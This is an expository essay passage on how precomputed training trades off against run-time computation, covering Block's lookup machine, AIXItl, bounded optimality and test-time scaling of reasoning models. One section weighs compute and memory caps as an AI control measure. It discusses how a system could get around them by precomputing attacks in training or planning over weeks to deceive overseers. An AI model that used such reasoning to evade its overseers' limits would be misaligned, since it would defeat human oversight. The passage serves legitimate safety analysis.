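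Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu (2026), in *The Structured Generic-Group Model*, note that it is very difficult to prove limits that apply to all possible algorithms. They extend the generic model to algorithms that exploit some of a group's structure. In a group of N elements, an algorithm that can use the structure of at most a fraction δ of them needs at least about 1/δ or √N steps, whichever is smaller. For example, an algorithm that can exploit one element in a million needs at least about a million steps in any large group.

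## Agents with a limit on computing time per step

An agent that acts repeatedly can have a fixed number of computation steps for each action but no limit on the work that went into its program. The codebreaker in Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan's model is in a similar position, with a fixed number of steps once her target arrives but unlimited time beforehand. How much the limit restricts what the agent can do depends on its program, which may already contain the answers.

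### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out how one particular person would answer. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

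In another version, the programmers store a tree with one reply to each thing the judge could type at each point. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense, a figure he calls an arbitrary guess. That is about 2⁵⁰, so the machine can find the right branch with about fifty yes-or-no comparisons. A cap of a hundred steps per reply would not affect this machine, but it would stop almost any program that had to work out what the judge meant.

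Block says that his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun and wrote it down. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's intelligence. The person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering, whereas Block's programmers did all their thinking before the judge typed anything.

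Block would count a machine's intelligence as its own if its designers had given it general methods for learning and solving problems. He was arguing against the view that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever it hears is intelligent. If a machine no more intelligent than a toaster can do this, then intelligence must depend partly on how a machine produces its replies.

### How large the table would be

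Block estimated that an hour-long test might contain a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, but there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ possible sequences of the judge's fifty sentences.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, argues from a simpler task. A man who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. He looks up each sum in a book, Book A, by turning to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and so on through twenty levels. Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰ and which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰.

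Book B is a pamphlet that lists the sums of all pairs of single digits and explains how to work through the columns and carry. Levesque also describes books that treat two digits, or ten, as a single large digit. His instructions imply the following numbers of lookups.

| Book | Stored sums | Lookups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| B (one digit at a time) | 100 | 600 |
| D (two digits at a time) | 10,000 | 300 |
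| C (ten digits at a time) | 10²⁰ | 20, plus the carries |
| A (the whole list at once) | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |

A cap of 400 lookups per list would exclude Book B, but the man could switch to Book D. A cap of 50 would force him to use Book C, which Levesque put at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. With a cap of one lookup, he would need a book that cannot exist.

Levesque argues that a man who learns Book B, C or D learns to add, because each method takes the numbers apart and combines the pieces, and would need little change to handle longer lists. Only Book A lets him rely on memory instead of adding. Levesque expects conversation to be even harder to fake with a table, since the range of possible remarks is much greater.

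Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest test that a machine like Block's could pass. He assumed 200 spoken words a minute and five bits of information per word, or about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Even a machine that filled the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), could pass a test of only 36.6 seconds, and multiplying its radius by ten would add 0.6 seconds.

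A store that large would also be useless, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber allowed time for one round trip during the test, the limit fell to 26.9 seconds for a machine about 4 million kilometres in radius. With a radius of one mile and a storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds.

Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is not a valid objection to the Turing test. Block had anticipated this kind of reply. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim, even if nobody could build the machine. Physical limits therefore don't refute his conceptual point, but they do resolve the more practical worry that a machine which passes a long test in the real world might only be looking up its replies.

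Block also thought a smaller machine might be enough, because ordinary people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to match them could combine a modest tree with some conversational tricks. Shieber's calculation does not rule this out, because it applies to machines that store a reply to everything. But the more a machine composes its own replies, the less obvious it is that all the intelligence belongs to its programmers. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's argument for a different reason. He locates the machine's failing in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

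The physical limits matter more than the conceptual dispute when thinking time is capped. Nobody can avoid the cap by storing a reply to every possible conversation, but designers can store larger precomputed pieces, as in Books C and D, so that fewer steps remain at run time.

### AIXItl: a limit on length and a limit on time

AIXItl is a theoretical agent with separate limits on storage and computing time. Marcus Hutter (2007) derives it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* from an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXItl chooses among agent programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle consists of one action and one observation.

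Each of these programs proposes an action and claims a certain amount of future reward. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never claim too much.
2. It discards any program longer than l.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs. If one takes more than t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its claim to zero.
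4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

AIXItl chooses its actions using programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Hutter proved that it does at least as well, measured by claimed reward, as any such program that has a proof, within a set length, that it never overestimates its own reward. The limit t applies to each program separately, so AIXItl itself may need about 2ˡ × t steps per cycle. If l is only 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

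A small example shows how the two limits interact. Suppose an agent receives one of 1,000 puzzles in each cycle. Each puzzle has one correct answer among 1,024 candidates, so an answer is ten bits long. Checking a candidate takes 10 steps. A 500-bit program can solve any puzzle by trying every candidate, which takes up to 10,240 steps. A longer program can store the first h bits of every answer, look them up in 50 steps, and search only for the rest. Its length is 500 + 1,000h bits, and it needs up to 50 + 10 × 2^(10−h) steps.

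| Bits stored per answer | Program length (bits) | Steps per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 10,240 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 370 |
| 8 | 8,500 | 90 |
| 10 | 10,500 | 60 |

If t is 100, a program that searches from scratch will usually fail, but an 8,500-bit program can solve every puzzle. The time limit is therefore severe when l is 1,000 but makes no difference when l is 10,000.

Finding the stored bits beforehand takes up to 1,000 × 10,240 steps, or about ten million, and neither limit counts them. AIXItl does most of this computation in the setup stage. The candidates include every table that fits within l, right or wrong, and the proof search has to identify those with sound claims. If proofs can be up to L bits long, the setup takes about L² × 2ᴸ steps. Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than programs, so the setup would take far more computation than any reasonable number of cycles.

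Hutter gives the example of RSA encryption, whose public key is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt a message quickly, but finding them takes far too long in practice. With enough setup time, AIXItl could in theory find them once and then decrypt every later message easily. For a 2,048-bit key, a program needs to store only one prime of about 1,024 bits, because it can get the other by division.

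The puzzle example assumes that a program can jump straight to any stored entry. A machine that reads its memory in order, such as a Turing machine with a single tape, might need 10,000 steps to reach the last of 10,000 stored bits. The full table would then save almost no time over searching.

An agent can also get around the time limit without preparation by spreading a computation over several cycles. AIXItl's candidate programs can do this because they keep their working notes from one cycle to the next. If a puzzle could wait, the 500-bit program could spread its 10,240 steps over 103 cycles, with at most 100 steps in each, and do nothing else until it finished. A cap per action therefore strictly limits the computation spent on a problem only when the agent has to respond at once.

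In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) objects to the limit on length because nobody knows beforehand how long a description of the world must be, and proposes a computable relative of AIXI without that limit. The objection is about programs that model the environment, whereas Hutter's length limit l applies to programs that choose actions. Without l, the programs that choose actions could contain tables of any size, and on a machine that can jump to any entry, the time limit t would restrict them much less.

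### Advice strings

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, typically describes work done in advance as an advice string that a program receives along with each question. The advice can depend only on the question's length, and the computation needed to produce it is not counted. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length, which means that the running time and the advice length grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

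Advice that is given without having to be computed can supply answers that no computation could produce. If we number all computer programs, a row of n ones can stand for the question of whether program n ever stops. One bit of advice for each input length is enough to answer every such question, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer them all.

Advice can also be short and useful but hard to find. Leonard Adleman showed that stored advice can replace the coin tosses in any fast randomised algorithm. Repeating such an algorithm enough times reduces its chance of error on any n-bit question to less than 1 in 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ questions, so a random string of tosses fails on fewer than one of them on average, and at least one string must fail on none. A program can store this string instead of tossing coins, but finding it by testing strings on every question takes exponential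 time.

Advice cannot replace all computation, as a count of the possibilities shows. With *a* bits of advice, a program can behave in at most 2ᵃ different ways. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways to answer yes or no to all the *n*-bit questions, so a program would need 2ⁿ bits of advice to be able to produce any of these sets of answers. That is as long as a full lookup table, or about 137 GB for 40-bit questions.

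Problems of practical interest have more structure than an arbitrary list of answers, so they may need less advice. But Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved around 1980 that if polynomial advice were enough for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a series of classes of problems that appear to get harder at each level, and most theorists doubt that it stops at the second. If they are right, an agent with limited time and storage cannot solve some large problems, no matter how long its designer prepares.

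### Bounded optimality: the designer's computation is free

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask what the best possible agent is for a given computer. They find older standards of rationality unsuitable. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every instant, which is impossible for an agent that needs time to compute. Calculative rationality requires the agent to eventually find the action that would have been best when it started computing, so a chess program can qualify even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Metalevel rationality requires the agent to choose its computations well, taking into account the time they use, but making that choice also takes computation and is often harder than the original decision.

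Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of actions. Let V(p, M, E) be the value that program p achieves when it runs on machine M in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is

p\* = argmax V(p, M, E), over all programs p that M can run.

The machine's limits restrict the program, because a slow program acts too late and a long one does not fit in memory, but the designer can use any amount of computation to find p\*. The designer can therefore decide in advance how the program should divide its time, which a metalevel-rational agent must work out during each decision. Russell and Subramanian defend this approach by arguing that designers control programs, which then generate the actions. They also show how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example.

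In the puzzle example, suppose the machine has 5,500 bits of memory and 100 steps per puzzle. The code takes up 500 bits, and the designer, not the running program, plans how to use the other 5,000 for stored answers. Storing five bits for every puzzle would leave 32 candidates for each, and the program has time to check only five of them, so it would solve about 16% of the puzzles. Storing eight bits for each of 625 puzzles would leave four candidates for each, so it would solve all 625 and very few of the others. The second plan is much better if all the puzzles are equally common. If they are not, the designer should choose the 625 that come up most often.

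### How training divides its effort

Bounded optimality assumes the designer has unlimited computation, but a real training run has a limited amount. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy model to examine when training will produce a system that does its own search at run time. It measures search in bits of optimisation power, one for each time the search halves the set of candidates, so picking one answer out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

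Suppose training has N bits to spend on n distinct tasks. It spends x of them on building a search procedure, which supplies f(x) bits on every task at run time. It divides the remaining N − x bits among the tasks, to fix the system's behaviour on each one directly. Each task then gets a total of

(N − x)/n + f(x)

bits, and training favours the value of x that makes this total largest. The first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because the tasks have to share the bits. The second term stays the same, because one search procedure serves them all.

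For example, if N is 1,000 and f(x) is 2√x, the best x is n², up to the maximum of 1,000. The last column of the table adds a rule that caps run-time search at 20 bits, equivalent to trying about a million candidates one by one.

| Tasks (n) | Bits spent on the search procedure (x) | Fixed bits per task | Run-time bits per task | Total | Best total with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 999 | 2 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
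| 10 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 400 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 63 | 63 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 63 | 63 | 21 |

Training does almost everything in advance when there is one task, but puts its whole budget into the search procedure when there are 32 or more. The limit on computing time per step makes no difference for up to ten tasks, but with a hundred it reduces the system's optimisation power by more than half.

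A penalty on run time works more gradually. If each bit of run-time search counts for only half as much, the best x falls to n²/4. With twenty tasks, training would use 100 bits for the search procedure instead of 400, and would fix more of the system's behaviour directly. With a hundred tasks, it would still use all 1,000 bits for the search procedure.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalising run time might discourage training from producing systems that search. They worry that such a system could pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. In this example, the penalty works well when there are few tasks, but with a thousand tasks it would have to cancel about 97% of the benefit of run-time search before it had any effect on what training produces.

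The model assumes that effort spent setting an agent's behaviour in one task does not help with any other. But training a neural network on some tasks often helps it with others. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network played well in positions it had never seen. When tasks have a lot in common, the effective number of tasks is smaller, and a cap on run-time search reduces performance less.

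### Restricting an AI's computing power and memory

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose run-time limits as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. They argue that developers could make an AGI safer by limiting its computing power and memory, so that its abilities would not exceed human ones by several orders of magnitude. They also suggest building in some human biases and restricting skills such as arithmetic. A survey, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), lists clock speed among the other restrictions they propose, and attributes their proposals to a fear that people could lose control of a superintelligent system.

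The case for such limits is strongest where the system cannot prepare its responses in advance. A system that tried to outmanoeuvre its overseers would have to respond to whatever they did, and the number of possible sequences of moves grows like the number of conversations in Block's table. The arguments of Levesque and Shieber then support the limit, because no store could hold a response to every sequence and the system would have to compute many of its responses within the time allowed.

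Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also limit memory, which makes it harder to replace computation with stored answers. In the puzzle example, a program restricted to 1,000 bits and 100 steps could hold eight-bit hints for only 62 of the 1,000 puzzles, no matter how much computation its designer used. Developers could impose both limits without understanding the system's goals.

The main reply is that a system needs good general rules, not a stored response to everything. Training can produce these rules using computation that the limits do not cover. Even a model that may run only once per step benefits from all of its training, as Jones's Hex programs did.

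A system with human-sized limits at run time can also have learned from far more experience than a person could. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which plays without looking ahead, was trained on 15.3 billion evaluations. A person who studied one every second would need about 485 years to get through them. The network takes up only about 1 GB at four bytes per parameter, so only a tight memory limit would exclude it.

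Run-time limits therefore protect people better against some dangers than others. An attack that works in the same way against thousands of targets is close to a single task in Hubinger and colleagues' model, so almost all of the computation for it could be done during training. Deceiving a particular overseer, who may ask new questions or change the rules, would probably require more computation at run time. Even then, a cap on computation per action would do little to stop a system that had weeks to plan, unless the developers also limited its total computation.

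## Reasoning models: longer thinking against more training

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, training on many different tasks builds a search procedure that the system uses at run time. Similarly, training teaches reasoning models a general approach to solving problems, which they apply afresh to each question. Because developers can vary how long such a model thinks, researchers can estimate how much training the extra thinking replaces.

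### Longer answers, more samples and search

A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP for every token it produces, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 140 billion FLOP per token. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as much computation as an answer of 100 tokens. The extra text lets the model split a problem into steps, detect a mistake or try another approach.

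A program can also have the model answer the same question many times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ, and the program needs a way to choose one. In majority voting, the program takes the most common final answer. In best-of-N sampling, a second model, called a verifier, scores all N answers, and the program takes the highest-scoring one.

Search uses the verifier to score partial answers. In beam search with 16 candidates, for example, the model writes 16 possible first steps. The verifier scores them, the program keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete. A model can also revise its answer several times, with its earlier attempts in its context.

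### A small model against one 14 times as large

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on 500 high-school competition problems. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and allowed up to 256 answers per problem. Their verifier judged each step of a solution. To train it, they had the model complete partial solutions many times and recorded how often the completions reached the right answer.

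The best method depended on how hard the problem was for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in a single attempt. In the two easiest groups, beam search did worse as the budget grew, because it found solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. Some ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps. In the next two groups, beam search did better than best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

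Choosing the method to suit each problem's difficulty took as little as a quarter of the computation that best-of-N needed for about the same accuracy, such as 16 samples instead of 64. This comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty.

They then compared the model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer to each problem. The larger model takes 14 times as much computation to train on the same data, and 14 times as much for each token it produces. If both models have the same total budget, the small one can spend the difference on extra work at run time. How much it can spend on each answer depends on R, the number of tokens the model will produce in use divided by the number it was trained on. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and use takes about 2. Against a model M times as large, the small model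 can therefore multiply its run-time compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R.

With M = 14, the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested give the following budgets.

| Tokens produced in use, per training token (R) | Run-time compute for each answer, compared with a single attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, especially when R was low. The larger model did better on hard problems, and on more of them when R was high. Snell and colleagues concluded that run-time and training compute are not exchangeable one for one. They gave the larger model no extra run-time compute. They also enlarged it without adding training data, so it was probably not the best model that 14 times the training compute could produce.

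*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion parameters did better than one with 405 billion on 500 problems from the same collection. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

### OpenAI's o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students. One chart shows that accuracy rose steadily each time the compute used for reinforcement learning was multiplied. In this training, the model attempts difficult problems and learns from feedback on its solutions. The other chart shows the same pattern for the compute used for thinking at test time.

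Each of these charts varies only one kind of compute, so they do not give an exchange rate between training and longer thinking. *T1* (2025) varies both in one chart, again for AIME. The chart compares a model at five stages of training, with output limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose with more training and with longer output.

OpenAI also reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with a single answer, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. GPT-4o, an earlier model without o1's additional training, went from 9% with one answer to 13% with 64. Repeated sampling therefore replaced very little of that training, although o1 probably also used more computation for each answer.

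Voting can fail even for a strong model, because it does not help when the model keeps making the same mistake. On biology questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of expert scientific knowledge, o1 scored 69.2% with one answer and 68.4% with a vote among 64.

### Epoch AI's rules by type of task

A year before o1, Villalobos and Atkinson proposed rules of thumb for how much extra inference could replace training in models like GPT-4. The table gives their estimates as multiples.

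| Type of task | Extra inference compute | Cut in training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that do not need specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or can be split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and many attempts are possible | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

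They had seen the last kind of exchange only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. They had a reason for caution in the results for Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, where extra attempts eventually stopped helping even when a single correct attempt counted as success.

A programming contest shows the benefit of easy checking on a smaller scale. OpenAI tested a model based on o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under contest rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model did not have to identify the correct programs itself because the judges' tests did so.

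Developers can also use extra training to reduce inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that training a smaller model on more data could cut the compute for each answer by a factor of about five, but would take about 16 times the training compute. Developers can also prune a model by removing the least important weights and retraining it, usually several times. Pruning a network to a tenth of its size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute if each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights. Their data on pruning came from image models.

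An exchange rate also shows how to divide a compute budget between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes a company that uses 1 unit of compute to train its model and 100 to run it. If ten times as much training compute lets the company use a tenth of the inference compute for the same performance, it can use 10 units for each and reduce its total from 101 to 20.

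The same reasoning works for other exchange rates. Suppose that 1% more training replaces r% of the inference. If a company spends T on training and I on inference, the extra training costs T/100 and saves about rI/100. The total is lowest when the two are equal, so

T = rI.

At r = 1.5, the AlphaCode estimate, training should take 60% of the total. One kind of compute should be more than ten times the other only if r is below 0.1 or above 10. Measured rates are much closer to 1, so Epoch AI expects companies to spend similar amounts on both, as long as each kind of compute can still replace the other.

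### Seventy attempts by a small model

A common guide for training is the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, which sets the amount of training data at about 20 tokens per parameter. This gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute used to run the model. A developer who expects a model to make many attempts at each question may therefore want to train it differently.

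Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, include that cost in what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, and k attempts take 2Nk FLOP for each token of an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

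Suppose a large model solves a problem 30% of the time, and a model with one-seventieth of its parameters solves it 2% of the time. The small model can make 70 attempts with the compute the large one uses for a single attempt of the same length. The chance that at least one of the 70 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%.

The small model benefits from this only if someone can recognise the correct answer. On average, 1.4 of its 70 answers are correct. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and the program picks at random from the accepted answers.

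| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Success with 70 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |
| All (no checker) | 2% | 2% |

If the checker accepts even one wrong answer in twenty, the small model loses its advantage. More attempts do not help, because they add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

Average success rates can also be misleading. If the small model solved a tenth of the problems 20% of the time and never solved the rest, its average would still be 2%, but 70 attempts at each problem would solve only about a tenth of them. Roberts and colleagues allow for this in one of their two versions of the law by estimating how the success rate varies between problems.

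Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied imperfect checking in a simplified mathematical model. A judge scores k answers, and a program chooses among them, favouring high scores. If the judge is perfect and the program always takes the highest-scoring answer, the error falls in proportion to 1/k² once k is large. With a poor judge, the error can start to rise after a certain number of answers. They saw a similar pattern when one language model judged another's answers to school mathematics problems. In their theory, extra answers lose some of their advantage over extra training data as the task gets harder.

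### Smaller models with longer training

Roberts and colleagues fitted their laws to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, and tested them on eight tasks. One version of the law predicts the model's loss, a measure of error, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

E is the error that remains however large the other quantities are. The other terms shrink as the model gets more parameters, training data and attempts. For a fixed run-time budget C, the number of attempts is k = C/(2N), so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts.

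They then compared small models that had unusually long training with the best models from a standard Chinchilla-style set. Every model had the same training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the same run-time budget, 2 × 10⁹ FLOP for each token of an answer. A model with 37 million parameters could therefore make about 27 attempts, while a model with 901 million could make only one. The table gives four of the eight results, with the number of parameters in brackets.

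| Task | Small model, longer training | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The small models did better on all eight tasks. The small model with 37 million parameters trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, based on the formula 6ND, which estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Small models also kept their lead after fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on a particular task. After one method of fine-tuning, for example, a small model scored 56% on SciQ and a larger one scored 29%.

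The results are weaker evidence than the number of wins suggests. On three of the four real tasks, both scores were below 2% before fine-tuning. In five of the eight comparisons, the standard model had 901 million parameters, so its training budget allowed only about five tokens per parameter, far fewer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The success rates also apply only if someone can recognise a correct answer.

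Roberts and colleagues extended their forecasts to a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 390,000 times the largest they tested. When they fitted the laws only to standard models and predicted the results of 21 models with longer training, the two versions of the laws had average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%. These results support the laws for small models, but not necessarily over such a large extrapolation.

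Companies already train small models for longer to make each answer cheaper. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 286 tokens per parameter, 14 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Roberts and colleagues' findings suggest that training small models for longer also suits a model that will make many attempts. Their findings concern how best to use a given amount of training compute, so they do not directly show how much training the extra attempts could replace.

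### Equal-performance curves from public test results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looks for a trade-off between longer thinking and more training in published test results for commercial and open models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The paper groups the results by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens each model produced, then averages the ten best scores in each group.

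On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens over the whole test to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. That factor is close to the one Jones found in Hex and is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 10 to 100.

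The models with less training produce 14 times as many tokens, but their inference compute is probably less than 14 times as high, because they tend to have fewer parameters and need less computation for each token. If both groups followed the Chinchilla rule, the models with a tenth of the training compute would be about a third of the size and would need only four or five times the inference compute. Actual models often depart from the rule, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

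The groups also combine models of different ages. A recent model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may benefit from methods that were not available for an older one trained with 10²⁵, which would make the difference in training seem easier to make up for. A curve through such groups does not show what happens when a single model thinks for longer.

The same caution applies to the limits Ruiloba Portilla found on longer thinking. In every half-year period, the average score stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. Scores for a given number of tokens rose over time, and on most tests the best-scoring model tended to use more tokens in later periods. But the runs with the most tokens and the runs with the best scores often came from different models. The data also leave out repeated sampling, which might have raised scores further.

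OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so comparing them avoids mixing model generations. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger model. The larger model uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so the computation per token differs by a factor of only about 1.4.

The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from longer thinking depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how well models use tools in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model's advantage from extra thinking was greatest on the harder tests.

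Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. The gpt-oss results suggest the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each increase in thinking, the gap between the two models widens when both think for longer, making it harder for the smaller model to catch up. That would agree with Snell and colleagues, who found that extra run-time compute helped least on the hardest problems. The gpt-oss evidence is thin because each slope comes from just two settings, low and high effort.

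### GPT-5's smaller training run

Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used more than the one before. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stage after pre-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, which used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training in most language models. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of ten without losing performance.

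Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, a developer could match it with $20 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. Tripling the post-training would add only $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the original pre-training.

Reasoning models shift some of the work from training to run time, because they write a chain of thought for each answer. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more computation.

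Epoch AI expected training runs to grow again, with GPT-6 using more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that tripling post-training added little compute because post-training was such a small part of the total, and that this would change as post-training grew. Ruiloba Portilla's data from August 2026 also suggest that training compute still matters, since models trained with more compute tended to score higher regardless of the number of tokens.

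### Inference during training

Training a model with reinforcement learning involves inference, because the model has to generate solutions, as it would for a user, before it can learn from them. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during its reinforcement learning. That is equivalent to 200 million answers of 10,000 tokens each.

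AlphaZero programs also trained mostly by running the search they would use in play. In language models, reinforcement learning has so far been a smaller part of total training, according to Epoch AI's estimates for three models.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | less than 1% |
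| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | less than 10²⁰ | less than 0.01% |

The last two figures exclude the computation other models used to produce training examples, which were an important source of these two models' ability. Before reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained its model on examples that included chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini.

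The share can also grow quickly. OpenAI reported that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI interprets this as compute for reinforcement learning, and calculated that if such increases continued, this stage could use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A shortage of suitable problems might slow that growth sooner.

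As a result, training compute is no longer a clear measure of the work behind a model. If a large model generates training data for a small one, a developer could count only the small model's training, or add the computation used to generate the data. Epoch AI raises the possibility of also counting the large model's training, but doesn't settle the question.

### Cheaper answers as training data

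A developer could also repeat this process with its own models. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI governance, has described how a developer could have a model think for a long time about many problems, then train a new model on its best answers. The new model could be more capable without being larger, and could then produce better answers for the next round. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, by learning from its own searches.

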